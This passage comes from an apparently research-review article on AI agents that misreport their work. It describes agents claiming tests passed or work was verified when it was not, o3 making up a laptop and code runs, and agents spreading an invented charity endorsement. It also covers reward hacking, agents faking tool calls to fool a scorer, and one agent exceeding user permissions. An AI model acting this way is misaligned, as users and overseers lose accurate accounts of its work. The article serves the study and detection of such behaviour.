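To estimate how common false claims are, they drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions and took one report from each where they could. After they removed messages that weren't work reports and some unclear cases, 435 reports remained. One author checked each report's claims against the conversation and the log up to when it was written, regardless of whether the user had complained or the agent had admitted anything. Another author verified the judgements.

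Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. With a sample of this size, chance could move the percentage by four or five points either way. The true share could also be higher, because the researchers did not count claims they could not settle from the records.

The random sample addresses the selection problem only for the overall rate. The researchers did not sort its false claims into the eleven subtypes, so the category shares still come from the admitted cases. Yang and colleagues also say that the 37.24% describes their sample and is not an estimate for all of SWE-chat. They took one report per session, so a report from a session with many reports was less likely to be selected.

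The figure is far above the 2% of sessions in which Zhang found severe misrepresentation of success, but the two studies count different things. Yang and colleagues count a report as unfaithful even if it only gets the number of to-do files wrong, which is not a severe error. A user can reasonably expect some unsupported claim in about one report in three and serious deception much less often.

### What a false claim costs

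Yang and colleagues traced what happened after the challenge in 286 of the admitted cases. They counted only exchanges that dealt with the disputed claim, including any repair of the work.

| Follow-up per case | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 4.3 | 3 | 9 |
| Tool calls | 35 | 19 | 86 |
| Recorded time (minutes) | 12.71 | 5.57 | 32.31 |

A typical case took about half as long as the mean, while one in ten took more than half an hour. The recorded time includes the agent's responses and tool calls but not the gaps before the user's next message. Users may have spent some of those gaps reading, testing or thinking, so the total time they lost could be much higher than 12.71 minutes.

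But the false reports did not cause all of this. The agent with the 225 passing tests would have had to push its changes to the right repository anyway. An honest report would have spared the user from discovering the problem, and perhaps from the delay. The averages also exclude false claims that nobody noticed, which did no harm during the session but may do a lot later.

Yang and colleagues labelled 40.28% of users' messages in these cases as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% of randomly chosen messages from other sessions. The share was still 30.71% when they left out the first complaint. Broken software annoys people even when the report about it is honest, so the comparison does not show how much of the dissatisfaction came from the false claim.

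### What developers and other users complain about

Tang and colleagues studied a larger set of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, of which SWE-chat supplied just over a quarter. They used a language model to find episodes where the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of these episodes to be genuine. The agent reported its own work inaccurately in 22.58% of 16,118 episodes. Only two problems were more common: breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%). An episode could count toward more than one problem.

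In one session, a developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent repeated its earlier claim more confidently, saying it had done a full review and that 10 out of 10 items were in place. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error because the database had no column to store it.

In 27.56% of the self-reporting episodes, the agent also broke an instruction, typically by falsely reporting that it had met a condition the developer set.

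In the episodes Tang and colleagues studied, agents rarely corrected themselves unprompted. Most episodes, across all kinds of problem, ended without a visible resolution. In the 1,504 that had one, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.49% of cases and unprompted in 2.99%. The method exaggerates this contrast because it includes only episodes in which the developer objected at some point, so it leaves out agents that caught their own mistakes before anyone complained.

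The share of episodes involving inaccurate self-reporting grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but this doesn't necessarily mean the problem got worse. The overall rate of episodes per developer message fell over the same period, so false reports may not have become more frequent. False reports also make up a larger share of episodes in command-line sessions (26.66%) than in code editors (20.36%), and command-line sessions became more common later in the period. When Tang and colleagues analyzed each setting separately, the share still rose, but the increase was not statistically significant.

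Complaints outside coding sessions look similar. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user did not expect. In 10.3% of these, the agent misreported its own actions, the fourth most common of 23 kinds of failure. Including false statements about files, tools and sources raises the share to 17.3%. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged and defined a function that the program never used, though it had reported otherwise.

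These percentages are shares of complaints. People post about what annoys or amuses them, and they can't post about failures they never discover. To compare complaints with experience, Mittal and colleagues showed short scenarios to 73 experienced users and asked whether they had experienced each kind of failure. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many participants had experienced it (rank correlation 0.03).

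The participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice, and they rated misreported actions as both serious and hard to notice. In one scenario, written by a language model from real posts, an agent reports creating a document and updating three others, but the new file is empty and the other three are unchanged. The user redoes the work by hand and then has to recheck every other success message from the session. Only 14 to 17 people rated each failure, and some had to imagine it, so the exact ranking isn't very reliable. But if misreported actions are hard to notice, studies that depend on complaints will miss many of them, which is another reason to prefer the random sample for judging how common false claims are.

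### What reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich took a different approach and measured how much of an agent's work its report mentions at all. Their "omission" is the share of logged actions to which no claim in the report refers:

Omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim ÷ all actions in the log)

This is much broader than leaving a gap in the work undisclosed, since every unmentioned file read adds to it.

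Suppose an agent plans to read the settings, edit a function and run the tests. It reads six files, edits the function twice, reads two more files and stops. It then reports, "I updated the function and ran the tests." The first claim matches one of the ten logged actions. The second matches none, because the agent never ran the tests. Omission, the share of logged actions that no claim matches, is therefore 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

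An honest report that said only "I updated the function" would also have had an omission value of 0.9. The measure does not distinguish false reports from true ones, so a high value does not by itself mean the report is faulty. Leaving out eight file reads does no harm unless the user needed to know about them.

Across 5,115 sessions, omission averaged 0.906, so the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Much of this is because the reports are short and the method matches each claim to at most one action, even if the claim is "I updated twelve files". A report with the typical four claims for 59 actions would have an omission of at least 1 − 4/59, or about 0.93. The median in the study was 0.949, not far above that minimum.

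A related measure, recoverability, is how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a language model each report without the log and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading, writing or running commands. They scored the list against the log using F1, which falls both when the list leaves out real actions and when it includes actions that never happened. The average score was 0.202 and the median 0.143. Again, the scores are low mostly because the reports are short. A reader who correctly identified four of 59 actions and listed nothing else would score 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59), or about 0.13.

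These values hardly varied with how the session had gone. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher when the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, and recoverability had no relation to how far the agent had strayed from its plan. Thin reports are normal, so a user can't treat one as a warning sign.

### Reports that follow the plan

The same study measured whether a report resembles the plan more than the log, which the authors call repair. They reduce the plan (P), the log (L) and the report (R) to sequences of action types and calculate

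C(R, X) = LCS(R, X) ÷ |R|

Repair = C(R, P) − C(R, L)

X is either the plan or the log, and |R| is the number of claims in the report. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of items that occurs in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. C is thus the share of the report's claims that match the plan or the log in order. Repair runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the report matches the plan better than the log.

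In the example, the agent planned to read, write and execute, and it reported writing and executing. Both reported steps occur in the plan in that order, so C(R, P) is 2/2 = 1. The log contains only reads and writes, so C(R, L) is 1/2. Repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For the honest report, which mentions only the edit, both values are 1 and repair is 0. Unlike omission, repair distinguishes the two reports.

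Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich calculated repair for the 2,327 sessions that had a plan, a log and a report. Median repair was zero, and repair was positive in 38.7% of sessions, so reports did not generally favour the plan over the log. But repair rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Reports tended to fit the log better when the agent had followed its plan exactly, and to fit the abandoned plan better when it had departed furthest. The correlation was almost as strong after the researchers controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and report sequences.

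This pattern is worrying because a user who has read the plan will find such a report especially believable. However, a positive value does not prove that any claim is false. With only about four claims per report, a single claim can change the result a lot. The action types are also coarse. In the session where an agent claimed that all tests passed after only searching the test files, the study counted the searches as executed commands, so a claim to have run tests would seem to fit that log. The measure also does not show whether the agent meant to mislead. An agent might use its plan as an outline for the summary and fail to update it.

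The paper draws no conclusions about how many claims were false, because the model that judged individual claims agreed poorly with human coding.

Much of the evidence from real sessions comes from one dataset, SWE-chat. Yang and colleagues relied on it, as did Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, and Tang and colleagues used it for part of their data. It contains sessions that developers of public projects chose to record between January and April 2026, before the release of models such as Claude Opus 5. About 83% of the sessions used Claude Code. The patterns may well persist in newer models and in private companies, but these studies cannot confirm it.

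### How a claim grows as agents pass it on

When several agents work together, they use each other's reports as evidence. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how this went wrong in the AI Village, a project in which agents pursue open-ended goals with their own computers and a shared group chat. In this case, the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and several Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International replied, sending separate rejections to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

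Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the charity Heifer had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", and took this to mean that Heifer had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof". In later emails, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable and had tested its loading speed, though another agent had run that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 then claimed that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer had "validated" it and was "deploying globally".

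Opus 4.1 had received and understood its own rejection. Its memory file contained both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning and suggests they held two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

Agents repeating a colleague's claim can't be the whole explanation. In a later project, agents promoting a puzzle game to journalists made up users and testimonials without a misleading message from a colleague to prompt them. They often did so after five to ten fairly accurate emails. However, these were sales messages, where exaggeration served the goal, and the models are now several releases old. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, and its seven emails were all truthful. The charity case does show how a claim can become separated from the evidence. Haiku 4.5 had a colleague's message saying that Heifer had validated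 the tool, so someone who checked only Haiku's records would have found apparent support for part of its claim and missed the rejections in the other agents' inboxes.

The same risk exists when an agent summarises what its subagents send back. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 says the model can pass on such claims unverified. That statement comes from another model, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had asked to compare a draft of the card with internal records. The draft had not mentioned the problem. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and said it planned to study such settings. The statement refers to internal reports and preliminary measurements but gives no rate, so it shows that the behaviour occurs but not how often. It is consistent with the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, in which agents that had to use subagents disclosed fewer of the remaining gaps.

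In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent stated a possibility as fact in an ordinary work report. The agent was trying to find out why an app played no sound, and it delegated part of the investigation. The answer was that one component *might* not be receiving audio. In its final report, the agent told the user that this component "doesn't carry audio data" and that the result was complete silence. No test had singled out that component as the cause, and later tests didn't settle the question either.

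False claims can reach later sessions in a similar way if an agent saves them in the project's files. The agent that reported 14 pending to-do files instead of 10 had also written the wrong total into a file that recorded the project's state. When the user questioned the number, the agent had to correct that file and submit the fix in a pull request. If the user had not asked, the next agent to read the file would have started from the wrong total.

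## When a model explains how it got a result, does it describe what happened?

Often it does not. A language model can give a fluent account of how it reached almost any result, and can do so just as easily when it never did the work. Researchers have good evidence that models misreport both their actions, such as running a program, and their reasons, such as why they preferred one answer to another. They know much less about what causes these errors and whether models ever mislead people on purpose.

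### The prime number and the laptop

In April 2025, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers. It had no tools in these tests, so it could not run code. Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*.

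A user asked o3 for a random prime number, then challenged the one it gave. o3 replied that it had "overwhelming statistical evidence" that the number was prime. When the user pressed further, it said it had tested the number with SymPy, a mathematics library for the programming language Python, and displayed the output, including performance figures. But the number was divisible by 3. o3 then blamed a typing mistake, insisting that it had generated a real prime and lost it through a clipboard glitch. It said it couldn't recover the original because it had already closed the interpreter, the program that runs Python code.

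o3 had no keyboard, clipboard or interpreter. The story holds together well all the same, because each new detail deals with the objection the user has just raised. Anyone who did not know that o3 lacked tools might well have accepted the typing mistake, since people do mistype long numbers.

The researchers collected more than a thousand conversations, some written by people and some by AI agents built to probe the model. In 71 of them, o3 claimed it could run code on its own laptop "outside of ChatGPT" and copy the results into its answer. They also counted 352 instances in which it made up detailed justifications for code it had supposedly run. These counts don't show how often ordinary users encountered the problem, because the researchers were looking for it. Two earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, behaved similarly. OpenAI's reasoning models falsely claimed to have used a code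 tool more often than its GPT models did.

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest several causes. Training that rewards only correct final answers may encourage a model to guess. Pretending to run code might even help a model solve some training problems, because writing out each step of an imaginary program is a way to work through the problem. OpenAI later blamed graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful.

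Another suggested cause is that OpenAI's software discarded o3's chain of thought after each turn, so the model could later see its answer but not the reasoning that produced it. If the user then asked how it had found the number, o3 had no record to consult, and it wrote something plausible instead of saying that it didn't know. This seems a good explanation of why o3 had to guess, but it doesn't explain why it guessed that it owned a laptop. The model's training text contains many people describing how they ran a program on their own machines, and o3 may simply have imitated them.

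An agent working through a harness is better placed than o3 was to report what it did, because its prompt normally contains its tool calls and it can look back at them. It may be in much the same position as o3 when it explains why it did something.

### Verified end to end

A model can give a false account even when it has access to the record. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (the same underlying model with different safeguards) lists five examples in which Mythos 5 fell short of a human researcher. In one, it reported a production release as healthy without properly verifying this. In another, it concluded from a test it never ran that it had found a security issue. It also tried to claim that a human had written its code, which would have exempted the code from a second review.

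In the example most relevant to explanations, Mythos 5 edited a workflow for reporting revenue and ran four checks on it, including a type check and a simulation of which operations the system would allow. None of the checks ran the workflow itself, but the model told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end", which means the whole process has run from start to finish. The user ran the workflow immediately and got an error.

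The model had run the four checks, so its claim was a smaller invention than o3's laptop. It seems to have combined several partial checks and described them as a complete one. After the failure, it admitted that it had relied on offline checks and had not run the application. Anyone with the log can confirm both points. But if the user had then asked why the model wrote "end-to-end", nothing in the log could have been used to check the answer.

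Anthropic chose the examples to illustrate the model's weaknesses, so they can't be used to estimate how often the problem occurs. They do show that it still occurred more than a year after o3, in a much stronger model that had tools it could have used.

### Answers that follow a hint

To test whether a model's stated reason is the real one, researchers change something in the prompt that should not matter and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the change influenced the model, even if the model's explanation doesn't mention it. Smyth and colleagues distinguish unfaithful explanations, which leave out what drove an answer, from overclaims, which misreport an action.

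Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, testing GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 kinds of reasoning task. In one set-up, the prompt began with worked examples whose correct answer was always A. The model was then asked, among other questions, whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence. With ordinary examples, it correctly answered that the sentence was plausible, explaining that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer. When the examples all had the answer A, and option A in this question was "implausible", the model said that the phrase was uncommon in soccer and probably came from American football or golf.

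Both explanations sound reasonable when read separately. Biases like this one lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the feature that had caused the bias.

Those models were not trained to reason at length, and reasoning models might disclose more of what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a professor favouring one option, the answer appearing in data attached to the question, and a message giving the answer and saying that someone had obtained it without authorisation. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

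Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. When the hint involved unauthorised access, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%, so R1 was especially unlikely to mention the hint that a user would most want to know about. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so the omissions weren't due to lack of space.

In another experiment from the same paper, closer to the work agents do, researchers trained a model in six environments, each with a flaw that let it earn a high reward for a wrong answer. The model learned to exploit the flaws on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six environments, it mentioned the flaw in fewer than 2% of its chains of thought, and it sometimes wrote a long argument for the wrong answer. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have taken the wrong answers for honest mistakes.

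### How much of the reasoning is real?

The hints in these experiments were simple enough for a model to copy the answer without writing anything down, so the results don't show that a chain of thought plays no part in the model's reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made this point in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When its researchers used hints that took real calculation to decode, the models nearly always did the decoding in their chain of thought, where a reader could see it.

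Long agent tasks involve a lot of work that a model cannot do without writing out steps or using tools, so its reasoning text and tool calls probably contain most of that work. Small influences, such as a habit of preferring familiar answers or a tendency to stop once the result looks finished, are more likely to go unmentioned. These influences would also best explain a bad report.

Another objection is that researchers planted the hints, and real tasks may contain fewer of them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of ordinary questions, asking separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both or no to both, and justified each answer with different facts. GPT-4o-mini did this in 13% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on did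 it in 0.04%.

Chen and colleagues found that the same model did not mention most of the hints it used, but their figure and the 0.04% measure different things. The 0.04% is a share of all question pairs and includes only explanations that led the model into a contradiction, whereas Chen and colleagues started from answers that a hint had changed. A model that rarely contradicts itself could still leave out what influenced its answers, so the low figure is better evidence of consistency than of openness.

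All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, on questions that take minutes at most, so they don't show how often current agents explain their results faithfully. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5's reasoning text is somewhat denser than that of earlier models and contains more jargon, which may make explanations harder to check even if they are no less faithful.

### Looking inside the model

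Experiments with hints show that an explanation left something out, but researchers have to examine the model's internal calculations to learn how it reached its answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They broke the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that correspond to recognisable ideas such as "ends in 5". They then traced which features led to which, and tested the links by suppressing some features to see what changed.

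One of their examples is the sum 36 + 59. The model used two paths at once. One produced an estimate near 92, and the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens.

The explanation describes a valid way to add two numbers, and it gives the right answer, but the model used a different method. This is probably because the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. It found its own method for predicting the results of sums, but it learned to explain addition from people who had used the method taught in school, and nothing in its training required the two to match.

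A harder example involved multiplying the cosine of a large number by 5 and rounding the result. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the researchers found no sign of the calculation inside it. When the user suggested that the answer was 4, the model worked backwards by dividing 4 by 5. It then presented 0.8 as the cosine and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. This would have looked to a reader like an independent check, although the model had started from the user's answer.

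This method captures only part of what happens in the model. The researchers say it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which were short. Nobody can yet use it to trace an agent run of several hundred tool calls and find out why the agent reported what it did.

Models do have some access to their own workings, so their descriptions of their own preferences can contain real information. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained GPT models to choose between options such as flats or loans, using randomly chosen weights for each option's features. The models saw only examples of choices, never a description of the weights. When the researchers later asked how much each feature mattered, the models' answers were related to the true weights, and further training made the answers more accurate.

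Lindsey (2025) ran a more direct test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, adding the pattern for a concept to a model's internal activity and asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. In a related test, he inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the conversation as if the model had said it. The model usually called the word an accident. But if he also added the pattern for bread to the model's activity before the word appeared, it tended to accept the word as its own and could make up a reason for saying it.

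The second result is evidence for both introspection and confabulation. The model appears to have checked the word against a trace of its own earlier activity, not just reread the conversation. But after the word passed that check, the model explained a choice it had not made.

### People do it too

Psychologists have found something similar in people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers praised the softness of identical stockings, but chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. In another experiment, people memorised word pairs, including "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked to name a detergent. Learning such pairs roughly doubled the chance that people gave the target answer, in this case Tide. They explained their choice by saying that it was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

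Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly cause it, using ideas they share with everyone else, rather than by observing the actual causes. In support of this, outsiders who had only heard about a situation tended to name the same causes as the people who had been in it.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the researchers used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, many explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The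 researchers call this choice blindness. Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" is roughly a version of this experiment for language models.

The comparison with human confabulation fits false reasons better than false reports of actions. The shoppers were wrong about why they took the stockings, but they knew that they had taken them. o3 was wrong about what it had done, which makes it more like Henry, the patient with brain damage who misremembered his own marriage. Human confabulation also usually comes from a gap in memory or self-knowledge. A model may have such a gap too, but its developers may also have rewarded it for sounding convincing, an explanation that Henry's case doesn't require.

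### Confabulation or lying?

A confabulating model and a lying model can write the same sentence, so telling them apart requires looking at what other information the model has or what else it does. Smyth and colleagues avoid the issue by counting overclaims without judging intent. They also chose not to question the agents afterwards, partly so that nothing in the runs would look like a test. Their results show that the agents had the information needed to report correctly, but can't show that the agents used it and decided to write something else.

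A model that makes incomplete work look complete may not intend to deceive. *Why do models task game* examines such cases and considers whether the model may be following a crude rule of thumb or sincerely trying to do what the user wants. An agent that has learned to end its reports with a list of ticks might add the ticks without checking them against the work.

An agent's reasoning text sometimes makes it less plausible that a false report comes from faulty memory. In one of the real sessions that Zhang studied, an agent had to convert a set of integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. It failed to convert one and deleted it. In its reasoning, it noted that it had removed a failing test and added that "most of the core functionality remains intact". The report it wrote immediately afterwards had the heading "Integration Tests Converted" with a tick beside it.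 The agent can't have lost track of the deletion, because it had just written about it. It may have considered the test unimportant, but the omission still looks much more like a choice than a lapse of memory.

Halstead and Westover argue more generally that reasoning text can reveal intentional deception. When a model gives a false answer without showing its reasoning, the cause might be hallucination, sycophancy or deceit, and the answer alone does not show which. In their example, a user gives o3-mini a short program for finding prime factors and demands that it carry out every step without shortcuts, then say whether it skipped any. According to a comment in the code, the number is prime, so this would take about 2,500 rounds of division. A model that plans in its reasoning to pretend it did them all intends to deceive the user. Such a plan is strong evidence of deception, but the hint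 experiments are a reason not to rely too heavily on this method, because a model may leave the plan out of its reasoning.

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether it cheated. *ALEval* gives models coding tasks that they can pass only by cheating, then asks a yes-or-no question about whether they "reward hacked", meaning exploited the test instead of solving the problem. It uses a model's actions as a proxy for its beliefs, so it counts a model that cheated and then denies it as lying. Of six models, three cheated in more than 75% of 103 tasks and the other three in fewer than 5%. Five of the six admitted their cheating more than 98% of the time, which *ALEval* interprets as a sign of confusion about the task rather than bad intent.

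That is encouraging, but a little less so than it looks. The three models that rarely cheated did so in five tasks at most, so their admission rates rest on very few cases. More importantly, a direct question is easier to answer honestly than an open request for a report, so an agent might admit a shortcut when asked but leave it out of its report. *The MASK Benchmark* found that many leading models of early 2025 did well on ordinary tests of truthfulness but lied fairly often when the prompt pressured them to. It also found that larger models were not more honest, although they knew more.

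A more revealing approach is to change what the model believes it will be rewarded for. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of each model on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty while the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other learned the reverse. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to edit a file that it had to edit to finish the task. A version of o3 from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 reported in *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026).

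A faulty memory would not depend on the grader's preferences in this way. The experiment shows that a model's dishonesty can respond to incentives, but it doesn't show that most overclaims are strategic, because it tested broken promises rather than work reports and used a version of o3 that is now old. A similar test on work reports would be very useful. If agents overclaimed just as often when they believed that graders rewarded candour, confabulation would be the better explanation.

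The most direct evidence would come from inside the model. Anthropic's analyses of Mythos 5 indicate that when it takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, it is aware that they are transgressive. Some of this awareness never appears in its text, so a chain of thought that shows no sign of it does not prove that it was absent. But the finding concerns actions such as going beyond what a user allowed. A model could represent one of those as forbidden and still have no comparable signal when it writes "verified end-to-end".

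Intent is easiest to infer when an agent tampers with the evidence. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to score well on a security test. Some agents expected the scorer to read their logs and tried out ways to falsify them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, which are hard to describe as confabulation. Mythos 5's attempt to pass off its own code as a human's is similar, because the false statement would have been useful to it in a specific way.

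There are probably several kinds of false report, and "lying" fits some better than others. The damage is the same for someone who relied on the report, but the distinction matters to whoever has to fix the model. Requiring an agent to consult the log before writing might reduce confabulation, but an agent that knows its report is false already has that information and needs a different incentive.

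### What an admission is worth

When a user challenges a false report, the agent often admits the error and explains how it happened. This admission deserves no more trust than the original report, although a person's confession usually would, because people seldom confess to things they haven't done. The agent produces both the report and the admission by the same process, and the user's complaint has just made clear what kind of answer would fit.

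o3's typing mistake was a confession of this sort. The model accepted blame, described a slip and apparently cleared the matter up, but it had never typed anything. Its admission made the user's picture less accurate, since it confirmed that there had been a program and a genuine prime. A model may also agree with an accusation merely because the user made it.

Tests that use admissions as evidence have the same problem. If a model says yes when asked whether it cheated, that is evidence of candor only if it says no after an honest run. A model that always said yes would look completely candid if the test included only runs in which it had cheated.

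An admission also tends to mix a claim about actions with a claim about reasons. An agent might say, "I didn't run the tests because I was trying to save time." The log can confirm that the tests weren't run, but not why. The agent may have given that reason because it is one a person might have. Confirming the action can make the stated reason seem more credible than it is. Mythos 5 showed awareness of this problem when Anthropic interviewed it about its own circumstances. It repeatedly asked the company to check its self-reports against evidence from its internal states, which is sensible advice even though it is also a self-report.

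A user is better off treating an admission as a hint about where to look. If the agent says it skipped the tests, the next step is to search the log for a test run. Asking the agent again why it skipped them will tell the user little more.

### Checking a reason

A log can show whether an agent ran a test, but not whether the agent's stated reason for an action caused that action. A reason is a cause only if the agent would have acted differently without it, and a log of a single run can't show what the agent would have done under other conditions.

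Suppose an agent says it chose one software library over another because of its licence. If the log shows that the agent never opened the licences, this explanation is doubtful. Even if the agent read both before choosing, something else may have decided the choice. A better test is to swap the licences and run the task again. If the agent still chooses the same library, the licence probably wasn't decisive. But agents vary from one run to the next, so the test needs many repetitions with each version. That is practical for a multiple-choice question, as in the hint experiments, but rarely for a task that takes several hours. The test also shows what tends to influence the agent, which might differ from what influenced it in the original run.

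*EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes fewer resources. The harness requires the model to declare why it is making each tool call, then records what the command did and compares the effects with the declaration. For instance, the two would not match if an agent declared that it was only inspecting a test file but the command changed the file. This produces a journal that people can audit later and that the harness can use to block calls before they run.

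The method was tested on tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Two open-weight models cheated in a total of 49 runs, and the journal exposed the cheating in 90% of them. The timing helps because an agent that states its purpose in advance can't adapt it to the outcome, the way o3 adapted its story to each objection. But the harness checks only whether the declared purpose fits the effects. If an agent declares that it is changing a test "to match the specification" and then changes the test, its statement fits. The journal can't show whether the agent cared about the specification or only wanted the test to pass.

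## Why does training produce reports that look finished, and can training correct it?

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program, a person or another language model. It can score only what it observes, so if it can't tell whether the agent did the work, a false claim to have finished can get a higher reward than an honest report that part of the work is missing.

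Training can also correct this, at least in part. OpenAI and Anthropic both say dishonest reporting fell sharply on their own tests. Their models still misled the user in most of the unfinished reviews in OverclaimBench, probably because the corrections work best on failures that developers know how to create and check.

### What the grader can see

Suppose an agent is asked to review 100 files and reads only 60. It could report that it reviewed 60, or it could claim that it reviewed all 100. A grader that sees only the report will probably score the false claim higher, because it describes better work.

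A grader that looks only at the end state, for instance by running tests on finished code, gives both reports the same reward because it never reads them. This does less harm than favouring the false report, but it doesn't discourage it. To reward honesty, a grader has to compare the report with the log or other evidence of what the agent did.

Developers also often give a single reward for a whole attempt, which can reinforce steps that nobody has checked, as Smyth and colleagues point out. If an agent fixes a bug, passes the tests and falsely adds that it checked the documentation, training reinforces the false statement along with the fix. Scoring each step separately would not help much if the grader still couldn't see whether the step took place. Even a grader that reads the full log may return only one score, as in WebRL, a method for training agents that browse the web.

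### A worked example

Suppose that a claim of completion earns a reward of 1 if the grader accepts it. The grader catches a false claim with probability d, and the agent then loses 1. An honest report of partial work earns 0.4. The average reward for a false claim is

(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−1) = 1 − 2d

If the grader catches a fraction d of false claims, overclaiming scores 1 − 2d on average, while an honest report scores 0.4. Training therefore favours overclaiming when d is below 0.3. Overclaiming scores 0.6 if the grader catches one false claim in five, but only 0.2 if it catches two in five. Training makes the kind of report that scored well more common, even if the model never does this calculation or intends to deceive anyone.

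If an honest partial report earns h and the penalty for a caught false claim is c, overclaiming earns more when

d < (1 − h) ÷ (1 + c)

Pass-or-fail grading is a particularly bad case. An honest partial report fails, so h is 0. A false claim that the grader catches also fails, so c is 0. The threshold is then 1, and overclaiming earns more than honest reporting unless the grader catches every false claim.

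A developer who can't improve the grader could change the rewards instead. Raising the penalty from 1 to 5 lowers the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1, and so does raising the reward for an honest partial report from 0.4 to 0.8. But a heavy penalty also punishes honest agents when the grader mistakes their reports for false ones, and a generous reward for partial work encourages agents to stop early. If finishing the job is worth only 0.7 after a penalty for long attempts, an agent that can get 0.8 for an honest partial report has no reason to finish.

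The effort a task takes also affects when an agent does better to overclaim. In the original example, where honesty earns 0.4, an agent that can earn 0.7 by finishing does better to overclaim if d is below 0.15. On an easier task where finishing earns 0.95, overclaiming is better only if d is below 0.025. Smyth and colleagues similarly argue that harder or more tedious work takes more effort to complete, while claiming to have completed it still takes little. They cite METR's finding that agents cheated most on its hardest tasks, which is consistent with this.

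### Full reward for a false claim

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a training task with this blind spot in *EnvOpt*. They had an AI agent, Codex running GPT-6 Astra, build practice tasks and grading programs for smaller models. In one task, the model had to deliver audio clips by an authorised route and report accurately on the delivery.

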